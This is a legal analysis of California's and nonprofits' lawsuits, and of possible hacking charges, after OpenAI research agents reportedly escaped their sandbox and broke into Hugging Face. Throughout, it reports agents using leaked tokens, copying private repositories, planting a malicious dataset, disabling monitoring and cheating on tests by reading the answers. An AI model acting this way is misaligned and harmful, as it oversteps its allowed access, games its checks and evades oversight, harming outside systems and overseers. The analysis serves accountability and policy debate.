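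Attorney General Rob Bonta has also described the incidents in stronger terms than the admission he attributes to OpenAI. His office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), but a loss of control is not necessarily a cyberattack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has independently confirmed 80 attacks.

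The count of 80 incidents shows that OpenAI's controls failed repeatedly, but not how serious the failures were. OpenAI has not yet answered the state's questions about the incidents. The state could use discovery to find out how many of them reached someone else's computer, when OpenAI learned of each one and what it changed afterwards.

### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

A plaintiff can win under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) by proving that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that a judge decides UCL cases without a jury, even when the government asks for penalties.

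**Unlawful** practices are those that break another law. The UCL lets a plaintiff sue over the violation, even if that law gives the plaintiff no right to sue. LASST bases its claim of unlawful practices on the CDAFA, and the four nonprofits base theirs on public nuisance.

**Unfair** practices need not break any other law. California courts have not settled on one test for suits brought on behalf of the public. Some weigh the harm to victims against the usefulness of the practice, while others require the plaintiff to show that the practice conflicts with a policy already found in a statute or the constitution. LASST argues that OpenAI unfairly leaves other people to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group refers to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations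 to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

The weighing test suits the plaintiffs fairly well because the judge would weigh how OpenAI tested its models. A sealed sandbox and a person watching the alerts would have kept nearly all of the benefit and removed much of the danger. In its defense, OpenAI can correctly say that testing models for hacking ability protects the public. It can also say that it had to remove the filters to measure what the models could do.

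**Fraudulent** practices are those likely to deceive members of the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone believed its statements. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, that could be enough. KPBS reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI could answer that its promises were worded too generally for anyone to rely on, or that they covered its products and not its research models.

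### The loss that a private plaintiff must show

The attorney general can sue under the UCL without having lost anything. Private plaintiffs could once do the same, but in 2004 California voters approved Proposition 64 to stop lawyers from suing businesses on behalf of people the businesses had never harmed. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

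LASST says no AI agent has hacked it, as far as it knows. It claims instead that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to explain the breach to regulators, civil society groups and the public, and that it gave three briefings. The four nonprofits also say they diverted resources from planned work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

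This argument has a good precedent. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let the California Medical Association sue the insurer Aetna under the UCL, after the association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an Aetna policy that it believed harmed doctors and patients. The court treated the paid staff time as a loss of money or property. However, the time counts only if the group spent it responding to a threat to its mission, not preparing for the lawsuit.

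LASST may have trouble with both conditions. It exists to make AI and other technologies safer, so OpenAI can argue that explaining a famous AI accident is part of LASST's ordinary work, not a diversion from it. Some of LASST's briefings covered the legal issues, which could look like preparation for a suit. Its best evidence would be a record of particular projects that it delayed or dropped in July and August, before it decided to sue. The four nonprofits have a harder task, because they need to connect their lost time to each of five companies, and time spent on OpenAI's agents does not show that Google caused them any loss.

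A loss of standing would end LASST's case without a decision on whether OpenAI did anything wrong. It would not affect California's suit.

### How the UCL borrows the hacking law

LASST could not sue directly under the CDAFA because it did not own the computers or the data. Instead, it can sue under the UCL and base its claim on an alleged CDAFA violation, but it can obtain only an injunction, not the damages that Hugging Face could claim. It also has to meet a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor enforcing the same section.

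LASST alleges three violations: that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone or something to access them, that it took or used data from them, and that it introduced a "computer contaminant", the Act's term for viruses and similar code. The agents did all three in an ordinary sense. They logged in with leaked credentials, copied private repositories and uploaded a malicious dataset. The difficulty is that the Act punishes a person who acts "knowingly".

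According to Lotz, LASST tries to meet this requirement by alleging both that the agents themselves knowingly accessed Hugging Face and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

The agents' chains of thought support the allegation about them. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST quotes one agent calling the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking" and cites the outside review as evidence that some agents recognised their conduct as out of scope and unethical. But a court would have to accept that software can know something in the legal sense and that its knowledge counts as the company's. No California appeals court appears to have done so.

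The allegation about employees fits existing law much better but has less evidence. By July 5, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken over the package software. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI knew before July 20 that the agents were inside Hugging Face. Willful blindness would require someone to have strongly suspected such an intrusion and deliberately avoided finding out. Employees who misread an alert were careless, perhaps very careless, but not willfully blind. The case would change if a message showed that an engineer had warned in early July that the agents would attack outside companies, and a manager had chosen not to look.

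### What Civil Code section 1714.46 removes and what it leaves

LASST relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed the section in 2025 as Assembly Bill 316. LASST claims that lawmakers acted after warnings that AI could escape human control, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

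The section bars OpenAI from arguing that its agents, not the company, are responsible because they chose to attack Hugging Face. It applies to OpenAI both as the developer of the models and as the company that ran them. In August, OpenAI described its agents as able to "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but it cannot use that description as an excuse.

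But if the plaintiff has to prove that an OpenAI employee knew about the access, OpenAI can still show that no human directed it and that nobody knew. The section does not prevent this, because it only takes away a defence, and OpenAI would be denying something the plaintiff must prove. The section also does not make an agent's knowledge count as the company's, so it solves less of LASST's problem than the complaint suggests.

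OpenAI can also still dispute causation. It might point out that Hugging Face's users had exposed their credentials and that the platform had its own flaws. That argument would matter more in a suit for damages, where a court can divide liability among everyone at fault. Here the plaintiffs want an order about OpenAI's future conduct, and other parties' weak security does not give OpenAI's agents permission to enter their systems.

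OpenAI has less to gain from disputing foreseeability, because its staff saw warnings in May and early July. California also notes that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI could argue that it foresaw hacking in general but not 700 agents cooperating against one company. That argument would probably fail, because courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events.

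It is also unclear whether the section applies to California's case. The section refers to AI that allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that this excludes the state, which sues for penalties on behalf of the public and does not need to have suffered any harm. California could reply that the people of the state are the plaintiff and that a public nuisance harms them. No appeals court appears to have interpreted this part of the section, which was less than a year old when the state sued.

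### Public nuisance when the main victim is one company

Public nuisance began as a way to deal with blocked roads, foul smells and polluted rivers. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property. It becomes public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The state generally has to prove that:

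- the defendant created the harmful condition or helped to create it
- the condition affects a considerable number of people
- the interference is substantial, meaning that it would bother an ordinary person
- the harm outweighs the social value of the defendant's conduct
- the conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

An attack on Hugging Face alone doesn't fit this definition of public nuisance well. One company suffered a break-in, it fixed its systems, and the attack ended in July. Many developers use the platform, but there is little public evidence that the breach interfered with their work. Similarly, lawyers would call a break-in at a shopping centre burglary rather than a public nuisance, even though shoppers may feel less safe afterwards.

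California therefore describes the nuisance as OpenAI's unsafe development, training and testing, IBTimes UK reports. The state says these practices exposed businesses, public institutions and internet users to unauthorised access. In this account, the breach is one example of a continuing condition, along with the break-ins at Australian government websites and the other alleged losses of control.

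The closest helpful precedent is a 2017 decision in which a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The paint poisoned children in separate houses, but the court treated safe housing as a resource that the whole community shares. California could argue that the internet's infrastructure is shared in the same way. Hugging Face distributes AI models and datasets to other developers, and RubyGems, which LASST names in its complaint as an earlier target, distributes code that many websites depend on. An attacker who tampered with either could harm thousands of organisations without attacking them directly.

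However, the paint was already on the walls of many homes, while OpenAI's agents mostly read and copied data. The worst harm that California describes, attacks "on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions" in the complaint's words as quoted by KPBS, has not happened. Judges can stop a threatened nuisance before it causes harm, but they generally want convincing evidence that the harm is likely, not just possible. The 80 incidents could provide that evidence if many reached outside systems, but the public nuisance claim would be weak if most stayed inside OpenAI's own network.

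The four nonprofits bring their nuisance argument through the UCL because it lets them try to rely on their lost staff time. To sue directly over a public nuisance, a private person must have suffered a special injury, different from the public's. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits point to both past incidents and future harm. Like California, they face difficulty proving the future harm, but for most of the defendants they have no figure like the 80 incidents.

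### How large the penalties could be

California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the most that the UCL's general penalty provision allows. If each of the 80 incidents is one violation and both OpenAI entities are liable, the total is:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

But the UCL does not define a violation, so California judges choose a method of counting that suits the facts. They have counted victims, days and individual advertisements. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $6.8 million against the retailer Overstock for misleading price comparisons. The trial judge had calculated it by the day. In 2022 another appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but counted brochures and other communications one by one.

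The same conduct by OpenAI could therefore produce very different totals.

| What the judge counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each day from May 26, when LASST says agents had reached the internet, to July 20 | 56 | $280,000 |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | About $3.5 million |
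| Each action that Hugging Face recorded | About 17,000 | About $85 million |
| Each person who saw a misleading safety claim | 100,000, as an illustration | $500 million |

A judge would probably hesitate to fine OpenAI for every recorded action, because the actions were steps in one attack. Counting each computer system the agents entered seems more natural and would give a small total. Large penalties are much more likely if California proves deception, since a company can repeat a false promise to millions of people. The state would then need to show which statements were misleading and how many people saw them.

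The judge must also consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was willful and how much money the defendant has. The constitutional ban on excessive fines sets a limit. California has to prove a case against the OpenAI Foundation separately, and if only the operating company is liable, every figure in the table falls by half.

### Why the profits and the injunction may matter more

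California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. UCL plaintiffs could traditionally recover only money that the defendant had taken from victims, but since 2024 a state law has let the attorney general seek profits as well. The amount has no fixed limit per violation, so it could far exceed $400,000.

The state would still have to identify profits that came from the misconduct. OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage, and its agents earned nothing by breaking into Hugging Face. California might argue that customers bought other products because they believed OpenAI's promises about safety. It might also try to recover the money OpenAI saved by not building better sandboxes or hiring more people to watch them. Both amounts would be hard to calculate.

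An injunction would have a more certain effect on how OpenAI works. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order California seeks would force the company to use monitoring systems and secure test environments. If OpenAI disobeyed the injunction, the judge could hold it in contempt, and the UCL allows a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately.

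LASST's proposed order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, which the law already forbids. The word "knowingly" would also create the same problem as in LASST's hacking claim, because OpenAI could say after another escape that nobody knew about it. An order requiring OpenAI to isolate its sandboxes would be easier to enforce, because the company would violate it by running the test with an open connection, even if no agent got out.

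OpenAI's best defence against an injunction may be that it has already changed its practices. Injunctions are meant to prevent future wrongs, so judges can refuse one if the defendant has stopped in good faith and is unlikely to start again. OpenAI says it has isolated its test environments better and put stronger controls on its agents. California can answer that the company also promised oversight before July, and that agents disabled some of its monitoring afterwards.

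### Whether California is singling out OpenAI

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that California was singling out the company for a problem every major developer had found. He had made a similar point when Florida asked for an injunction against the company.

OpenAI can fairly say that an order against it alone would leave similar dangers elsewhere and give its competitors an advantage. KPBS reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places where they should not have been. Whitmer accepts that LASST's legal argument would also apply to other companies' incidents, but his group has so far sued only OpenAI.

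As a legal defence, though, the argument is weak. A company that breaks the law generally cannot escape liability by showing that others broke it too, unless the state targeted it for an improper reason such as retaliation. Nobody has published evidence of such a reason here. The argument could even hurt OpenAI, because if every major laboratory had identified the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to claim that it was surprised.

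The four nonprofits avoided the objection by suing five companies at once, but their case is less specific as a result. California can describe what OpenAI's staff saw in May, June and July, while the nonprofits can say much less about what happened inside Google or Meta.

### Whether a court can supervise model training

A judge who ordered OpenAI to test its models safely would have to decide what "safely" means and then check whether the company had complied. Most judges know little about training AI models, and the methods change every few months.

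Courts have done comparable work before. In 2020 a judge of the same San Francisco court ordered Uber and Lyft to stop classifying their drivers as contractors, a change that would have altered the basis of their business in California. An appeals court upheld the order, but voters soon approved a measure exempting the companies. In the federal antitrust case against Microsoft, the final judgment of 2002 set up a committee of three software experts who could inspect the company's source code. A judge could appoint similar experts to inspect OpenAI's sandboxes and logs.

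How well this would work depends on what the order requires. An expert can check whether a sandbox has a path to the internet, whether someone reviewed an alert within an hour, and whether OpenAI told the owner of a computer that an agent had entered it. Nobody can yet check a model's alignment with the same confidence. According to Hindustan Times, eight states that sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A judge would have no accepted test of whether OpenAI had met that condition.

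The four nonprofits' request avoids this problem, since an order to stop all development of new models would be fairly easy to understand. But one state judge would have to halt the work of five of the world's largest AI developers, including work on models that have never escaped, while developers elsewhere continued. In October the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Their support makes a pause easier to imagine, but they did not agree to let a court impose one.

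California judges can also decline to decide a UCL case that would draw them into complex economic policy or require an injunction too burdensome to supervise. An appeals court did this in 2007 in a suit over nursing home staffing levels, reasoning that a state health agency was better placed to enforce the rules. The five developers will probably cite that decision. It applies less well to California's suit against OpenAI, because no state agency has the power to inspect or stop a dangerous test, and OpenAI would go on setting its own conditions for testing if the judge declined to act.

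## Whether the Hugging Face breach was a crime

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over the Hugging Face breach or announced a criminal investigation. On the facts known so far, OpenAI and its employees probably did not commit a hacking crime. The main federal hacking law applies to people who intend to enter a computer without permission, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

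An investigation may be under way in secret, since Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI and federal grand juries hear evidence in private. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, in this case until July 2031.

States can prosecute hacking too. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reports that Delaware's Department of Justice served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI a year after approving the company's restructuring. The department handles both criminal and civil cases, so the subpoena alone does not show which kind it is considering. California's attorney general could also have brought criminal charges, but he chose a civil suit, which has a lower standard of proof.

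On June 2, a month before the breach, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the federal hacking law against people who use AI to break into computers, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). The order can give such cases more attention, but only Congress can change what a prosecutor has to prove.

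The Justice Department had sounded more lenient in August 2025, when the head of its criminal division said in a speech about digital assets that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* takes this as a sign that the department is unlikely to charge AI developers without clear evidence of criminal intent.

### The four offences that could apply

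Four offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, could apply to a break-in like this one. The table quotes their main words and gives the mental state required for each part.

| Offence | The act | The result | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2)(C) | "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" (intent) | "obtains" information "from any protected computer" (no separate mental state) | 1 year; 5 years if, for example, the information is worth over $5,000 |
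| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" (knowledge) | "intentionally causes damage without authorization" (intent) | 10 years if the loss is at least $5,000 or another listed harm occurs; otherwise usually 1 year |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" (intent) | "recklessly causes damage" (recklessness) | 5 years on the same condition; otherwise 1 year |
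| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" (intent) | "causes damage and loss" (no separate mental state) | 1 year |

The term "protected computer" includes any computer used in interstate commerce, so it covers almost every server on the internet. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, so secretly copying a file might not count. "Loss" includes the victim's reasonable costs of investigating the break-in and repairing its effects.

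The CFAA's definition of a person includes corporations, so a prosecutor could charge OpenAI itself. A court could fine the company and put it on probation with conditions on how it runs its tests. The usual maximum fine for a corporate felony is $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater.

### Where the case is strong and where it is weak

A prosecutor could prove most of these elements fairly easily. The agents logged in with other people's credentials, ran code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private repositories. According to Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, Hugging Face said it had to rebuild compromised machines, replace its secret keys and hire outside investigators. This is good evidence of damage, which probably cost well over $5,000. Alston & Bird (2026) point out that a human who knowingly did the same would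 have committed a crime.

The difficulty is the word "intentionally". OpenAI's employees intentionally started the ExploitGym test and switched off the models' hacking filters. But as far as anyone outside the company knows, they meant the agents to stay in their sandboxes. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information, so that the law would not apply to people who accidentally access someone else's files.

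The agents sought access on purpose. Above the Law cites two scholars, Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that courts should judge intent by how a system functions, without asking whether it has a mind. Even if a judge agreed, the prosecutor would still need to charge a human or a company, because the agents are not persons under the CFAA.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why the government has not charged OpenAI, since the Morris worm was also "an experiment that escaped the lab". Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program in 1988 that copied itself across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He said he had not meant to crash anything. In 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction, ruling that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but did not have to prove he intended the damage.

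The Morris ruling helps OpenAI. Morris designed his worm to enter other people's computers through security flaws, so he planned the access, even though the damage was accidental. OpenAI's employees seem to have planned neither the access nor the damage.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could charge OpenAI with reckless damage. They argue that running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and a limited connection to the internet could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. They also cite a 2021 case in which a federal judge in Georgia let a civil CFAA claim proceed against Porsche over a software update that accidentally damaged a car's system.

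But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The Ninth Circuit's 2019 model jury instruction for this offence, which federal judges in California use, requires the government to prove first that the defendant "intentionally accessed a computer without authorization". Porsche had sent its update to the car on purpose. The charge would fit a company that deliberately sent an agent into a rival's database to copy prices and accidentally crashed the database, but not a company whose agent was never supposed to leave the company's own systems.

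### Convicting OpenAI through its employees

A company can be guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it while doing their job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court established this in a 1909 case about illegal railway rebates. The engineers who ran ExploitGym were doing their jobs, and OpenAI wanted the results, but OpenAI could be guilty only if one of them committed the crime. A 2009 appeals court ruling against the tobacco company Philip Morris, quoted in Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, held that corporate guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

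A prosecutor might ask a court to treat the agents as employees. Just Security expects this kind of argument to become more common as companies let AI systems make decisions. But software isn't an employee, and it would also be hard to show that the agents acted for OpenAI's benefit. They were cheating on a test OpenAI was using to learn how dangerous its models were, and an employee who fakes a safety test is usually working against the employer's interests.

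**Pooled knowledge** could help a prosecutor when no single employee knew enough. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The bank failed to report these withdrawals, as the law required. Its lawyers argued that no employee knew all the relevant facts. The appeals court allowed the jury to add up what different employees knew, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing up its work.

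The same method would help a prosecutor against OpenAI. Different teams each noticed some of the warning signs in May, June and early July. Added together, their observations arguably show that the company knew its agents could escape and would attack computers that blocked them.

Even that combined knowledge does not include the fact that the agents were about to enter Hugging Face. More importantly, the CFAA requires intent, which is harder to piece together from several employees, because combining what they each knew doesn't show that any of them had a plan. Even in the bank's case, where the crime was failing to file forms, the court required evidence that the bank had acted willfully, and found it in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duty.

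The agents' reasoning would not prove that OpenAI knew, either. Some of them wrote that what they were doing was probably unauthorised, and OpenAI's computers stored the text. But a company is not taken to know everything in its files, and pooling covers only what employees know. The case against OpenAI would be much stronger if an engineer had read those messages during the attack and let it continue.

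**Willful blindness** lets a prosecutor treat someone as knowing a fact that they took care not to learn. The Supreme Court set out the test in 2011 in Global-Tech v. SEB, a civil patent case that drew on criminal law. The defendant had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to look for relevant patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that the person must believe the fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it, so carelessness and even recklessness are not enough.

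On the published record, OpenAI's staff did not avoid looking, since they investigated the June 27 alert before letting the test go on.

A prosecutor might have a better argument about monitoring. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report that models under evaluation ran on a system OpenAI did not monitor by default. It would be willful blindness if a manager had kept monitoring off because they suspected it would show agents attacking other companies, but not if they had done so to save money or time. Willful blindness counts as knowledge, but a prosecutor would still have to explain how it proves an intention to enter Hugging Face.

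### The agent as an innocent instrument

People can commit crimes through someone who does nothing wrong. If a thief asks a hotel porter to fetch a suitcase that belongs to another guest, only the thief is guilty. Section 2(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Principals*) punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if they did it themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) explains that this allows a prosecution in which the only guilty party is the person who used the innocent agent.

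This rule suits software better than the others because it doesn't require the agent to be a person, have a guilty mind or work for anyone. If an OpenAI engineer had told the agents to get the ExploitGym answers from Hugging Face by any means, the engineer could hardly have used the software's actions as a defense.

But under Section 2(b), the person who causes the act must do so willfully, with the intent that the underlying crime requires. The section covers a guilty person who acts through an innocent instrument. The Hugging Face case involves many such instruments, but no known guilty person. Section 2(b) also differs from aiding and abetting, which concerns helping another person commit a crime and is Florida's theory in its ChatGPT investigation.

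A prosecutor might say that OpenAI caused the hacking by training the agents to do it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes one agent that exploited a security flaw to read the program it was supposed to recreate. It copied the answer, and the training rewarded it for finishing the task. Training like this may well have caused the later behaviour, but OpenAI says the training was a mistake. To satisfy section 2(b), someone would have had to keep the reward because they wanted agents to break into other people's computers.

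Prosecutors could not use California's Civil Code section 1714.46, which bars civil defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, to establish the missing intent. A state civil rule cannot change the elements of a federal crime, and the Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt.

### How different facts would change the answer

If OpenAI's agents had never left a sandbox before July, the company would have had no warning, and no one there would have committed a crime. Hugging Face might still have been able to sue for negligence.

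There were some general warnings. The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points to the paper, written partly by people at OpenAI, that introduced the ExploitGym test on May 11. GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the test's targets, but 90 of them did not count because the model had used a different security flaw from the intended one. That result suggested that agents would look for unexpected routes, but it didn't show that they would leave the test and attack a company, so it would be weak evidence even of recklessness.

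**Earlier escapes that managers knew about.** This version is closer to what happened, because OpenAI's technical report describes two earlier episodes involving Hugging Face. On May 13, an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for a file. On May 26, agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. One agent then set up a program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

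These episodes may be the most important facts for a prosecutor because they involve the same victim and the same method. OpenAI says an internal team saw agents reach the internet around that time, but not whether the team knew about the tokens. An employee who knew about the tokens would have had much more specific notice than one who saw only a sandbox leak.

Other reports suggest that escapes were not a surprise. The Decoder quotes an anonymous employee who told TIME that "models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them". According to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident. A prosecutor would want to know who gave that warning and who received it. The employee's remark helps both sides, since it shows that staff knew about the danger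 but tried to fix it.

Managers who knew of earlier escapes could count as reckless, but they would still lack the intent to access Hugging Face that the CFAA requires. California's civil complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. Even if true, that would not by itself show that OpenAI knowingly broke into a computer.

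The answer could be different if the agents had killed someone, for example by attacking a hospital and shutting down its ventilators. State homicide laws include crimes that require only recklessness or serious negligence, so a prosecutor could charge managers without proving that they intended the hack. In 2020 the utility PG&E pleaded guilty in California to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained equipment started a wildfire.

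Such cases are still difficult. Just Security describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors said Ford's executives knew about the defect and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. The article contrasts this with the case of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents of threatening people or running out of control. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The earlier escapes at OpenAI were specific and repeated, like the dogs' earlier incidents, but nobody had been hurt in them.

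Suppose a manager reads that agents have been using strangers' tokens on Hugging Face. The security team warns that the agents will certainly do it again unless someone closes the connection. The manager orders the team to run the test again with the connection open because the results are due on Friday.

A hacking charge becomes plausible at this point. Courts sometimes hold that a person intends a result when they are practically certain it will follow, even if they don't want it to. A prosecutor could combine that principle with section 2(b) and charge the manager with causing the access. OpenAI could be guilty too, since the manager was doing their job and acting for the company. An engineer who started the test without having seen the warning would not be guilty. No court has applied the CFAA this way to an AI agent, and the defence would argue that a high risk is not practical certainty.

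OpenAI's conduct in July falls short of this. Before restarting the tests, it removed the credential the agents had been sharing and blocked the flaws it knew about. The agents then escaped through a flaw nobody at OpenAI knew about. The fixes were inadequate, but they are good evidence that the company did not want the agents to escape.

The decision on June 27 to let the test continue looks worse, because the agents kept control of the package software for another week. But the activity that staff saw that day was inside OpenAI's own network, and a company commits no crime by letting an agent hack its own computers. The case would be much stronger if emails showed that someone had also seen traffic to outside systems that day.

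### Concealment as a separate crime

Someone who had no part in a break-in can still commit a crime by covering it up. In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had taken data about some 57 million riders and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, had testified to the FTC ten days earlier in its investigation of a previous breach. He did not tell the FTC about the new one. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward honest security researchers, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

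A federal jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and actively hiding it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025. Sullivan had not hacked anyone, and Uber was the victim of the hack.

OpenAI announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach the day after it made the connection. It may have been less open about other incidents. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, California's complaint alleges that the company admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Keeping quiet about an incident is generally not a crime unless a law requires a report or someone is trying to obstruct an official inquiry.

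Misprision would be an awkward charge because it requires that somebody committed a felony. In Sullivan's case the hackers were people, and they pleaded guilty. If no person committed a crime when the agents entered Hugging Face, hiding the episode could not be misprision. It could still be obstruction, which does not require an underlying felony.

The risk of an obstruction charge has therefore grown since July, as the FTC and a Senate subcommittee have opened inquiries. An employee who deleted messages to keep them from the FTC, or who handed over an agent's log as genuine while knowing that the agent had faked it, could face prison even if the breach itself was legal. Cruise's false report about its robotaxi crash led to a similar criminal case. Such charges are much easier to prove than hacking by an AI agent, because they concern what a human knew and did.

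### Proposals for new offences

A simple reform would make it a crime to run an AI system recklessly if it then breaks into someone else's computer. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya identifies a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing such a system should be an offence. Mondaq suggests that legislatures could lower the mental state required for some crimes to gross or ordinary negligence. The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would also create criminal liability for hacking by AI agents.

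Under a recklessness offence, OpenAI's warnings in May and June would be the main evidence against it, and its repairs in early July would be the main defence. A drawback of such an offence is that recklessness depends on what the defendant knew, so a laboratory that studied its agents carefully would be more exposed to prosecution than one that never checked. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down their reasons for every decision to weaken a safeguard, since they can use a careful risk analysis to answer a charge of recklessness, but the same document could also be evidence that the company saw the danger and went ahead.

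The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead have the law treat an AI system's acts as a company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, calls this elegant but objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would make no difference to its guilt, and that a court would have to infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which could be expensive to prove.

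Slabe proposes a crime of failing to prevent harm, based on a British fraud law. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence could cover a research model like OpenAI's. The company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Australia's government is considering a similar offence after the Medicare breach.

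This proposal would deal with the problem of intent better than the others, and it would not reward a company for staying ignorant. It has some American precedent. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges that included willfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme.

If Congress set the threshold for harm at deaths or very large losses, the offence would not cover the Hugging Face breach, but a low threshold could turn every minor escape into a criminal case. Defendants would also object to having to prove their own innocence. The Supreme Court has let legislatures put the burden of proving some defences on the accused, so courts might uphold a well-drafted law, especially if it applied only to companies.

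Congress could also make executives personally responsible. In United States v. Park (1975), the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees was tried because rats had got into a food warehouse in Baltimore. He knew about the problem and said he had left it to reliable subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. The government did not have to prove that he intended the violation. Executives can defend themselves by showing they were powerless to prevent it.

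Park's fine was only $250, but courts can also send people to prison under the doctrine. Two executives of an Iowa egg company were each sentenced to three months in prison after the company's eggs gave people salmonella, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

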